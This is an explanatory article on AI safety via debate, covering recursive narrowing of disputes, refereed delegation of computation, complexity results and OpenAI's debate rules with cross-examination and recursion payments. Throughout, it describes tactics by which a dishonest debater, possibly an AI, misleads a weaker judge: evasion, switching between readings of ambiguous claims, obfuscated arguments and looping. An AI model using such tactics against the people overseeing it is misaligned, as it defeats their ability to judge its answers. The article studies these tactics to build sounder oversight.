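# Settling a debate over a long derivation by checking one disputed step

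## How checking one step can settle a long argument

In AI safety research, debate is a way to get a trustworthy answer to a question that the person asking could not reliably answer alone. Two debaters who know more than that person argue for competing answers, and the person judges who has won. The debaters may be AI systems or human experts, and a weaker AI model may take the judge's place. In some versions, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small claim, and the judge decides the debate by ruling on that claim without weighing the whole argument.

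*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this zero-sum game, which the paper treats as open to experiment. In the original version, each debater chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experiments usually assign the roles instead. The honest debater gets the correct answer and argues for it truthfully, while the dishonest debater gets a worse answer and may mislead.

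Answering a hard question usually takes a long argument. A derivation is an argument whose conclusion follows from its premises through many smaller inferences. Some derivations are chains, like a calculation in which each line follows from the one before. Others are trees, in which several sub-claims support the conclusion and further sub-claims support each of those.

If the premises are true and the conclusion is false, at least one inference between them must be unsound, meaning that it can produce a false result from true claims. If every inference were sound, each result in turn would be true, including the conclusion. In a chain, the inference that produced the first false line is unsound.

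In a tree, the search can start at the top. A false claim rests either on at least one false sub-claim or on true sub-claims that do not imply it. In the first case, the search moves to the false sub-claim and repeats the check. A tree six levels deep with three sub-claims under every claim has 729 claims at the bottom, but the search descends only six levels. It stops at a bad inference or at a leaf, a claim small enough for the judge to rule on directly.

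A bad step refutes the derivation but leaves the conclusion open, because people often reach true conclusions by bad arguments. To infer from a failed argument that the debater's answer is wrong, the judge has to assume that a debater with the right answer would have given a sound argument.

### A dispute over 1,024 steps

Suppose two parties run the same program from the same starting point for 1,024 steps and report different results. A referee, acting as judge, can carry out one step but not all of them. "State 512" means everything the program holds in memory after 512 steps. The parties agree on state 0 but disagree on state 1,024.

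The referee asks both parties for state 512. If their reports differ, they diverged in the first half of the run, and if the reports match, they diverged in the second. The referee keeps that half, where the parties agree at the start and disagree at the end, and repeats the question at its midpoint. Because 1,024 is 2 to the power 10, ten comparisons leave a single step. The table shows the search when one party made its only mistake at step 700.

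| Comparison | State compared | Reports | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | match | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | match | 700 |

The referee now takes state 699, which both parties accept, carries out step 700 and checks whose state 700 matches the result. The number of comparisons grows very slowly with the length of the run. A run of about a million steps needs 20 comparisons, and one of about a billion needs 30.

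A dishonest debater gains nothing by inventing intermediate states. Whatever state it reports at a midpoint, the two debaters still agree at the start of one half and disagree at its end. If it has made several errors, the search may find a later one instead of the first, but any one of them is enough to decide the debate against it.

### Refereed delegation of computation

Computer scientists had built systems on this principle before anyone applied it to AI safety. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client with a weak machine that rents computing power from servers it does not trust. The client gives the same job to several servers and is sure to get the correct answer as long as at least one is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of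 the computation's length, as in the example above. Their prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs and ran on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol for a narrower class of computations.

The state of a real program is too large to send back and forth, so the servers send a hash of it, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same fingerprint, so the referee can compare fingerprints instead of states, and a server that has sent a fingerprint cannot later swap in a different state.

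*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to machine learning. A client pays two providers to train the same neural network on the same data, and they return different networks. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters, so the parameters, together with some working values of the training algorithm, can serve as the state. The providers send fingerprints of a series of saved states, and the referee finds the first interval in which the fingerprints diverge. The providers then rerun that interval, saving states more often, and the process repeats until one training step remains. *Verde* drops the binary search here because, with fewer than 100 fingerprints in a round, sending them all at once is quicker. With 20 saved states per round, each provider repeats under 6% of the original run.

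A single training step of a large model is still too much work for a referee with little computing power, so the referee then compares the individual operations inside that step, such as one matrix multiplication, and finds the first one on which the providers differ. Recomputing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The scheme at least doubles the computation for the job, since two providers do the same work. Cryptographic proofs of correctness need only one provider, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself.

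Verde's guarantee depends on at least one provider being honest. If every provider cheats, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining provider's wrong output. The guarantee also depends on honest providers getting identical results, and with neural networks they often do not. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ slightly, and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that forces the same order everywhere. It slowed a Llama model with one billion parameters by roughly 60% on a large data-centre GPU, and made training on a smaller GPU take more than four times as long.

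*TAO* (2025) describes a system that allows for rounding differences by counting two results as matching if they differ by no more than a tolerance set for that kind of operation. It too narrows a dispute to one operation, but the tolerance makes the last check less clear-cut. The adjudicator compares the result with a theoretical limit on rounding error or, where that limit is too loose to be useful, calls a committee vote.

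### What debate can decide in theory

In refereed delegation, both parties hand over their states, and comparing them shows where to look. In debate, only one party, Alice, has to state the result and the midpoint. The other, Bob, raises an objection (a statement that a particular claim or inference is wrong) by saying which half contains the falsehood. A new round then begins on that half. This is recursion, because the outcome of the smaller dispute decides the larger one.

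Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, with 15 below 50 and 10 above. If Alice claims there are 26, she must also misstate the count for one of the halves, or her numbers will not add up. Bob points to the wrong half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until she is lying about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition at each step and test whether that last number is prime.

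"AI Safety via Debate" uses this kind of game to show how much debate could decide in principle. Its result concerns PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE includes perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. It also includes simulating a process for exponentially many steps, if a description of the process at any one moment stays small. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time program that can judge the debate, and optimal debate with that judge gives the right answer. Polynomial time means that the program's running time, like the memory above, grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

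The proof is short because it leans on a textbook theorem. Every problem in PSPACE can be put in the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

which reads: there is a first move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a next move x₂, and so on, such that a fast check H on the question q and all the moves comes out "yes". Let Alice choose the moves marked "there is" and Bob the moves marked "for every", and let H be the judge. If the true answer is yes, Alice has a reply to everything Bob can do. If it is no, Bob has a reply to everything Alice can do. Under perfect play, then, the winner is whoever defends the truth.

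Repeated halving explains why the textbook theorem holds. A machine whose next step depends only on its 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so after that many steps it must have stopped or begun to repeat itself. Suppose Alice claims that it ends in "yes". In each round, she names the state at the midpoint of the remaining steps, and Bob picks a half to dispute. After 300 rounds, one step is left for the judge to check.

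Alice has to know the state halfway through a computation of 2³⁰⁰ steps, which no physical computer could run. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the advantage even on a limited computing budget. In the basic protocol, as explained in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent uses far more. The number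 of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. These protocols assume that the computation splits into steps a person can judge. The written-out version may also be too long for any AI system to produce.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured how much of a debate the judge has to read. They treat the disputed computation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of one gate he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, Alice's value for that gate and the two values that feed into it. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 gates. They also prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm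 of the question's length. Bits are a crude measure of a person's effort, since a sentence can take much longer to understand than to read.

### Four conditions

The 1,024-step dispute ends cleanly because it meets four conditions. An argument in ordinary language can fail any of them.

The parties have to name where they differ. In the example, each must report a definite state, so a mismatch is easy to see. In an informal argument, a speaker can be vague, answer a different question, or change position halfway through. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* reports that when OpenAI researchers tried informal debates between people, the dishonest debater could often avoid committing to a clear position. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues also suggests that requiring commitment helps the honest side. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing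 six pixels in all to a judge program that could not see the rest. The honest side won 74.4% of the time when the liar could leave its false answer open, and 88.9% when the liar had to name one digit in advance. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of commitment, because any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar when it had not named a digit.

The states have to be precise, because two people can accept the same sentence but mean different things by it, and the search then misses the point where they actually disagree. Many everyday claims are also matters of degree. If ten independent steps are each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%, so a debater can present an uncertain conclusion as settled without any single step looking wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point so that an opponent can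 attack overconfidence, but they concede that people judge such arguments poorly. They also note that halving fails for simulations with random noise, because a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable.

The honest party has to know which half of the derivation contains the error. An honest server knows because it has run every step itself. But a debater may know from an experiment or a different derivation that a conclusion is false, without knowing where the opponent's argument fails. Arguments built to exploit this, called obfuscated arguments, turned out to be the most serious obstacle to the method.

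Finally, the referee has to be able to check one step. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8, on page 1729, is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they reach a single inference, which may involve terms such as "free functors" and "left adjoints" from a branch of algebra the judge has never studied. The judge may still see that the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept, much as one can follow a syllogism about imaginary animals. Alice cannot then blame an earlier line, because by calling this the first mistake she accepted everything before it.

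Readers will probably be uneasy with this example, and with reason. Outside mathematics, the last step often depends on what a word means or how strong a piece of evidence is, so a judge can't settle it by checking its form alone. People also tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. A judge with a false belief about the final claim can therefore rule the wrong way, however well the debaters have narrowed the dispute.

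## Rules that make a debater name the disputed claim

A referee who asks two servers for state 512 gets two definite answers to compare, but a person in an argument can decline to give one. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving encountered this problem at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, when they staged debates on physics puzzles with people standing in for AI systems. At first they set few rules. The debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters, and a judge who knew less physics picked the winner.

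*Writeup*, their account of the project, describes how the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or call it too vague to answer. One puzzle was about icebergs melting in a tub of water. A floating iceberg displaces its own weight of water, so its meltwater fills exactly the space the ice took up below the surface, and the water level stays the same, even if the ice is denser in some places than in others. The honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the density varied through the iceberg. The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two icebergs of different densities.

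Neither question looks odd by itself. Someone who wanted clarification might have asked the same thing, so a judge who doesn't know the physics can't tell that the debater is stalling. After a few such exchanges, the judge also struggled to keep track of which questions anyone had answered. Often the two debaters mostly restated the best part of their own case in slightly different words.

A more careful judge would probably not have solved the problem. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes imagined someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. Even a listener who follows every word can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters know which one to look into, and the researchers tried to write rules that would use that knowledge.

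The researchers had also noticed that whoever controlled how the problem was broken down had a large advantage. A dishonest debater would often break it down wrongly, then fill in the pieces with true statements that together led to the wrong answer. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack such an argument than when they had built their own. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry about an imbalance between attack and defence, which is familiar from competitive policy debate. The researchers also worried that speaking first or last might help a debater.

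### The 2019 rules

Each round starts with a claim that one debater defends and the other objects to. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, so neither can decide what the other must respond to. An argument consists of two to four sub-claims. The argument and the claim or objection it supports can total at most 250 characters, or about 40 words. To save space, a debater can give a phrase a number and use the number from then on.

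The debaters then read each other's arguments and write their objections, again at the same time and within 250 characters. A debater may object that a particular sub-claim is wrong or that the sub-claims don't support the conclusion. The second kind of objection lets the honest debater answer a misleading case built from true statements.

Each debater must now concede or challenge each objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. A challenged objection may become the subject of the next round, and whoever loses that round loses the whole debate. Challenging an objection therefore makes sense only for a debater who is willing to risk losing the debate if the objection turns out to be right. An honest debater who has made a small mistake can concede it and keep the rest of the argument.

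This rule deals most directly with evasion. In the free-text debate, the honest debater asked about varying density and the dishonest debater put off answering. Under the new rules, the honest debater would write an objection that the water level doesn't depend on how the density varies, and the dishonest debater would have to concede it or challenge it. The dishonest debater could still ask what the objection meant, but the rules move such questions from the main exchange to cross-examination, so asking one no longer changes the subject.

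Debaters sometimes have reason to concede even when the objection is wrong, though. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. They gain by raising any objection that would give them a better chance, even if the objection is weak. The honest debater, who will probably win anyway, may do better to concede a mistaken objection than to risk the whole debate on it. *Writeup* lists this as a problem the researchers had not solved, since it makes it hard to say what a judge should conclude from a concession.

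If any challenged objections remain, one of them becomes the subject of a new round. One debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection, each with a new argument of two to four sub-claims. Their other disagreements drop out of the debate. A depth limit set in advance caps the number of rounds.

The debate ends when it reaches the depth limit or when no challenged objections are left. The judge then decides whether the claim in the final round is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it. In the 2019 version, the judge received all the rounds in one document but was supposed to use the earlier ones mainly to understand the last one. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited people to try to win as the dishonest debater. By then, judges had five minutes to rule on the final round.

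Each debater writes at most 500 characters in a round, so the judge of a five-round debate reads at most 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, excluding any cross-examination.

The rules didn't settle who should choose the objection for the next round. For the time being, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose, "in order to be conservative". If the honest debater can win even when the opponent chooses, a fairer method should not make them lose.

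Under this arrangement, the honest debater should be on the right side of whichever dispute the opponent picks, because they raise only objections they believe and challenge only objections they think are mistaken. But the opponent can still pick the dispute that the judge will find most confusing. The arrangement also requires someone to know which debater is dishonest. The organisers of an experiment know this because they assigned the roles, but a person using debate to get an answer from two AI systems does not.

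### Counting the primes up to 20

*Writeup* illustrates the rules with a prime-counting dispute much like the one Irving and colleagues used. The dishonest debater claims there are 9 primes up to 20. The honest debater correctly objects that there are 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

To support the answer of 9, the dishonest debater splits the range at 10. Each half contains four primes, so the debater has to overstate at least one count, and claims five primes up to 10 and four above. They could also have claimed four and five, or made both counts wrong by claiming six and three.

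The honest debater objects that there are only four primes up to 10. If the dishonest debater concedes this, their total falls to 8 and they lose the argument. They dispute it instead, so the next round is about the primes up to 10. The dishonest debater now splits the range at 5 and claims three primes up to 5, which is right, and two between 5 and 10, where the honest debater finds only 7.

| Round | Range in dispute | Dishonest count | Honest count | Dishonest debater's supporting counts |
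|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 20 | 9 | 8 | 5 up to 10, and 4 above 10 |
| 2 | up to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 up to 5, and 2 between 5 and 10 |
| 3 | between 5 and 10 | 2 | 1 | none needed |

The dishonest count is one too high in every round, but the range shrinks, so by the third round the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10.

The word "between" is ambiguous in this example. If "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the only prime in the range is 7, and the dishonest debater's count of two is false. If it includes 5, the count is true, but 5 is also in the other part of the split, the primes up to 5. The argument then counts 5 twice, so its two parts don't add up to the number of primes up to 10.

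The argument fails on either reading of "between", but in a different place on each. A dishonest debater can exploit this by waiting for the objection before choosing a reading. They can say that "between" includes 5 if the honest debater disputes the count, or that it excludes 5 if the honest debater disputes the addition. In the worked example, the honest debater prevents this through cross-examination, which means questioning a copy of the opponent that knows only what the opponent knew when making the statement. The copy replies that the range runs from above 5 up to and including 10, so the honest debater objects to the count.

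### The revisions of December 2020

Further debates exposed more problems, which Barnes and Christiano listed in *Debate update* in December 2020, along with the changes they had made in response. One change was to stop asking whether claims were true. Their example of the difficulty is the sentence "The King of France is bald." France has no king, so the sentence isn't true, but calling it false suggests that there is a king and that he has hair. Two debaters could spend a long time on a question like this without getting any closer to settling what they disagree about.

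Under the revised rules, the two debaters give competing answers to a question. In each round, both write and answer several sub-questions to support their main answers, and either may propose a different answer to one of the other's sub-questions. Barnes told Filan that the judge sees a question, each debater's answer to it, and the supporting sub-questions with their answers, then picks the better main answer. In the last round of the prime dispute, the judge would choose between "two" and "one" as the number of primes above 5 and up to 10.

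A debater who offers a rival answer commits to more than saying that the opponent is wrong. The judge also gets two definite answers to compare, much as the referee in a computing dispute compares two reported states. Rival answers also allow debates about practical questions, where no answer is simply true, such as Barnes's example of where to go on holiday. One debater suggests a place, and the other objects that your passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that you can pay to have it issued faster, and that this would cost less than the more expensive flight to the other destination. The debaters now disagree only about how two prices compare, which the judge can check without being a travel expert.

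### True sub-claims that mislead

Another change addressed arguments whose parts are all true but which mislead as a whole. If the honest debater has to dispute one sub-claim, they can't refute such an argument, because every sub-claim is true. In the example about primes, there are three primes up to 5 and two from 5 to 10 if the range includes 5. Both statements are correct, but they don't show that there are five primes up to 10, because both counts include 5.

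Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding one more question to every argument: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? They call this a meta-debate question because it is about the argument itself. The honest debater can choose it for the next round, accept both counts, and explain that 5 was counted twice. The debate then narrows in the usual way, but its subject is now the supposed link between the sub-claims and the conclusion.

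The 2019 rules already allowed objections to an argument's overall structure. The revision made structure a standing question in every round, which fits the new question-and-answer format. Disputes about the link can be harder to settle than this one, where anyone can see that 5 appears in both ranges once someone points it out. If a physics argument uses the wrong framework, the honest debater may need several more rounds to explain why the argument's true statements are irrelevant.

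Barnes also suggested to Filan that debaters could argue about whether a claim relied on a dubious method of persuasion, that the rules could ban some kinds of rhetoric, and that monitors separate from the judge could watch for anything suspicious. The December list of changes does not include these ideas.

### Paying to choose the next dispute

The rules still had to specify who decides where the debate goes next. Letting the judge decide would be fair, but the judge doesn't know which alleged mistake is real and would be guessing each time. One alternative was to let both debaters propose a dispute and pick one at random. This doesn't require anyone to know who is honest, and it gives the honest debater some say.

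But it allowed a new tactic, which Barnes and Christiano call looping. The dishonest debater could ask the same question again in another round whenever the draw went in their favour. The debate could go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge could understand. A depth limit would stop it, but the repeated rounds would have used up the limit, and the judge might have to rule on a claim that was still far too complicated.

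Barnes and Christiano let a debater give up a small part of their score to decide where to recurse. They call the points given up a recursion payment. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up the points. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses where to recurse. If both are, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

Suppose, for illustration, that a debater gets 20 points for winning and none for losing, and loses one point for each choice they make. An honest debater who needs five choices to reach the opponent's mistake wins and finishes with 15 points. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can also make five choices, but there is no mistake to find, so they lose the debate and finish with −5. Under this rule, repeating the same question lowers their score each time without bringing them closer to a win.

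The payments also make it harder to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that she worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because the method would be useless if most debates ended in draws. Without a charge for choosing, a debater about to lose could always turn to a pointless question that nobody could settle.

The penalty for each choice must be high enough to discourage stalling but low enough that the honest debater still gains by finishing the search. With the numbers above, the penalties cancel out the reward for winning once the search takes 20 choices. Twenty choices are enough to find one bad step among about a million if the honest debater can halve the remaining steps each time. If each argument has a few sub-claims of very different sizes, the search could take more choices, and the penalty would have to be lower.

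The point system still depends on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is. An honest debater who doesn't know has to give up points to guess and may never earn them back.

*Debate update* also lets debaters answer with probabilities and replaces a win or loss with a score for how accurate those probabilities are.

### Later protocols and the last word

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes debates that drop these rules and have no explicit tree of claims. The two debaters and the judge write in a single running transcript, and nobody tells the judge to concentrate on one disputed point. The debaters learn what convinces the judge, and the judge learns which norms of debate tend to lead to accurate decisions. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle than a fixed structure, but also to make some questions extremely laborious to resolve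 and perhaps others impossible. These questions are harder because the judge is once again evaluating the entire argument.

Without a fixed structure, the order of speaking matters more. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, discusses recent experiments in which one AI model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge decides. According to the post, the critics gained an advantage by saving their best criticism for the final turn. The post recommends borrowing from American policy debate, where each speaker gives a long opening speech and later a shorter rebuttal that may not introduce new arguments. The side defending the proposal speaks first and last.

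The post doesn't change any of the OpenAI rules and reports no experimental results for its proposal. Its author added a note on 30 May saying that they had only just found the two 2020 posts describing the OpenAI work. A strict ban on new arguments would also be hard to combine with recursion, since each new round exists to let the debaters introduce sub-claims they haven't stated before. A former competitive debater who now works on AI debate commented that human competitions require each side to present its whole case at the start, whereas debate with recursion is for arguments that may be too large to write out.

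The problem that the post describes can also occur under the 2019 rules. Because both debaters write at the same time, neither has the last word on the other's argument within a round. But they can still raise objections when the debate reaches its depth limit, and there is no further step for conceding or challenging those objections. A debater could save a misleading objection until then, and the judge would have to assess it without help.

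The same commenter suggested that recursion payments would help here, because a debater who sees a bad argument at the end can give up a little of their score to get another round and answer it. For free-text debates, the commenter proposed a looser version of the policy-debate rule. Each side would set out its full case in its first speech, and could add an argument later only in direct response to something new from the opponent. A critic who could have pointed out a faulty step earlier would then not be allowed to do so in the final speech, though the judge would have to notice and disregard the late criticism.

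## Cross-examination and the meaning of a contested claim

In the prime-counting debate, a single question about the word "between" exposed the fault. The meaning of phrases in the physics debates was harder to establish. The character limit forced debaters to refer briefly to concepts that were often new to the judge, and descriptions that short can usually mean several things. The OpenAI researchers ran into this problem especially after they introduced recursion.

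*Writeup* reduces the tactic to a simple pattern. To establish Y, the dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two reasonable readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. The dishonest debater defends the true reading if the honest debater disputes X, and switches to the false one if the honest debater disputes the inference. This closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, says they only meant a modest one.

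A dishonest debater can defeat narrowing with an ambiguous claim because recursion examines one part of an argument at a time. When two parties dispute a run of 1,024 steps, the mistake stays in one place as the search narrows. An ambiguous argument fails on either reading, but in a different place on each, and the debater chooses the reading after seeing which part the opponent has attacked. Recursion also separates a claim from the surrounding text, which might have shown what the claim meant.

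The judge can't rule against a debater just for making an ambiguous claim, because the honest debater has the same character limit and will inevitably make ambiguous claims too.

### What an iceberg displaces

In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. This is wrong because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, and the escaping air weighs almost nothing.

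Suppose the iceberg is 1,000 litres of ice, weighing about 900 kilograms, around a 100-litre bubble that lies entirely below the waterline. It displaces 900 litres of water. When the bubble opens, water fills the hollow, and the iceberg settles until 900 litres of ice are submerged.

| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 800 litres | 900 litres |
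| Air | 100 litres | none |
| Ice and air together | 900 litres | 900 litres |

If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, from 800 to 900 litres, but the water level depends on the total displacement, which hasn't changed. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase, though an increase would raise the water level.

The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" has other ambiguities. It might mean the space the ice takes up underwater or the displacement caused by the ice's weight, which is larger because it includes the submerged air. "Weight" can mean mass multiplied by gravity or the net downward force, which differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. "Displacement" might also include the air the iceberg pushes aside. Any of these differences could change whether a statement about displacement is true.

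If a claim had only two readings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent meant. Switching between meanings becomes dangerous when a full explanation would take more text than the judge can read, because some ambiguity then remains after every answer. The honest debater can also try to explain the switch to the judge by pointing out that the opponent earlier needed the total displacement to rise but now defends only a rise in the displacement of the ice. *Writeup* reports that this might sometimes work but did not seem reliable in practice. The researchers expected more trouble with unfamiliar concepts, since most judges can at least understand volume and displacement.

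### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination takes away the dishonest debater's chance to choose a reading late. Under the 2019 rules it works as follows.

1. When a debater writes an argument, an objection or an answer to a question, the organisers save a copy of that debater as they were at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent picks one of those texts and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters.
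3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters, without knowing what has happened since or which branch the debate has followed.
4. The opponent may ask a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to use.
5. The chosen question and answer go into the transcript in place of an argument, with a note of who gave the answer.

This is straightforward with a language model, since an operator can rerun the model on the debate text up to the statement in question. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, so the questioning itself takes none of the judge's time.

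In effect, the rules define a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant when they wrote it. This definition doesn't cover the original puzzle, which neither debater wrote, so Barnes and Christiano later added a "question-definer", a person with about the judge's knowledge of physics who tells the debaters what the puzzle means. The question-definer can read other puzzles from the same set to see which simplifications are used in them, but doesn't see the debate or the answer.

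In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the volume of ice. *Writeup* follows three possible responses:

- The copy usually answers that it means only the ice. The honest debater quotes this and attacks the inference, since a spill requires the total displacement to rise, and a rise in the ice's share doesn't show that.
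- The copy usually answers that it means the ice and the air. The honest debater then attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air doesn't sink with the ice but escapes.
- The copy refuses to answer or replies that neither option is right. The honest debater rewords the question to meet the complaint and, if that fails, quotes the replies to show the judge that the opponent is being evasive.

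The last case is the least certain, and the researchers only hoped that their response to it would work. They argued that evasion should at least weaken a debater's position. A debater who replies that a claim is badly framed and neither true nor false can't comfortably rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the reply.

If the copies answer inconsistently, the honest debater can quote an answer that contradicts what the opponent is now saying. Repeating the question makes this easier, since an answer that a copy gives one time in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts. Repetition can also hurt an honest debater who words answers loosely. If one answer in twenty is careless, the dishonest debater has a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer in ten attempts, and may show the judge only that one. A reader of *Writeup* asked whether honest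 debaters could have the same problem when they use a term in two senses, but thought that showing the context would probably prevent it by making clear which sense applied.

Debaters can also cross-examine each other before any point is in dispute. They can ask which claims the opponent accepts to build a set of agreed claims that the judge can treat as true.

### States too large to describe

A formal version of the ambiguity problem involves a long computation like those used to explain the PSPACE result, except that each state contains more information than the whole debate transcript can hold. Alice, who is dishonest, claims that the computation ends in a certain state. At each midpoint, she can describe the state only partially.

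Bob can handle the first round. The true start leads to one midpoint state, while a different midpoint state would lead to Alice's false ending. The two states differ in at least one bit, so Bob asks Alice for that bit and disputes whichever half of the derivation her answer makes false.

A round or two later, the states at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be partial descriptions. Exponentially many complete states may fit Alice's description of the middle and follow from some version of the start, and exponentially many others may fit it and lead to some version of the end, even though no single state does both. Bob can't find the faulty half with a manageable number of questions, because Alice can choose each answer to be consistent with the half he seems likely to dispute.

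Cross-examination lets Bob question copies of Alice saved at the beginning of the debate. He can ask them for any bit of any state, and they don't know which part of the computation the dispute has reached. If, for each bit, they give one answer more than half the time, these majority answers together form a complete record of the computation. The record is far too long for anyone to read, but it fixes Alice's position as firmly as if she had written it down in advance. Since the record leads from the true start to a false ending, it contains a wrong step, and Bob can direct the halving towards that step.

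The last step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice states the bits as recorded, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks the early copies for that bit. Each copy has a better than even chance of contradicting her, so the probability that ten in a row fail to do so is below one in a thousand. If the copies have no usual answer for some bit, Bob can quote their conflicting answers.

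Bob has to know how the copies would answer, since he can't ask about exponentially many bits. *Writeup* assumes that he does, because the two debaters are copies of each other and know the same things. But each debater could spend its effort on its own side of the case and learn little about the other side. It might help to run both debaters as parts of a single model, so that they share its intermediate calculations as well as its training.

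### Why separate copies add power

The researchers concluded that cross-examination raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). A yes-or-no problem is in NEXP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, meaning time that grows like 2 raised to a fixed power of the question's length. The proof itself may be exponentially long. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and theorists believe it is larger, although nobody has proved this.

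Suppose a network has 2³⁰⁰ points, too many to list, but a short program can check whether any two are linked. Alice claims that the points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. The proof would be a list of 2³⁰⁰ colours. If Bob asks Alice for the colours of two linked points, she can always name two different ones, even if no such colouring exists.

Now Bob asks one copy of Alice about one point and another copy about the other. Neither copy hears both questions, so they can't adjust their answers to each other and have to rely on a colouring fixed in advance. If no suitable colouring exists, every fixed colouring gives the same colour to some pair of linked points. Bob names such a pair, and the judge checks that the points are linked and that the copies gave the same colour. Bob can also ask two copies about the same point to check that they are using the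 same colouring.

Complexity theorists already knew of a similar effect in interactive proofs, where a fast verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. With one prover, a verifier can settle any problem in PSPACE. With several provers who can't communicate during the questioning, the class grows to NEXP, and two provers who each answer once are enough. The verifier gains by comparing their answers, much as police do when they question suspects in separate rooms. Unlike opponents in a debate, however, the provers are all on the same side, so none of them tells the verifier where the lie is.

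*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys results about games that more closely resemble debate, with two opposed players and a fast referee. When both players see every move, these games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. When the player arguing for "yes" forgets earlier moves and the opponent remembers them, the class is exactly NEXP. A copy saved early in a debate resembles a forgetful player because it has no record of later moves. But debate lets both sides question copies, which is more like a game with two forgetful players, and for those games Feigenbaum reports a result that is only almost exact.

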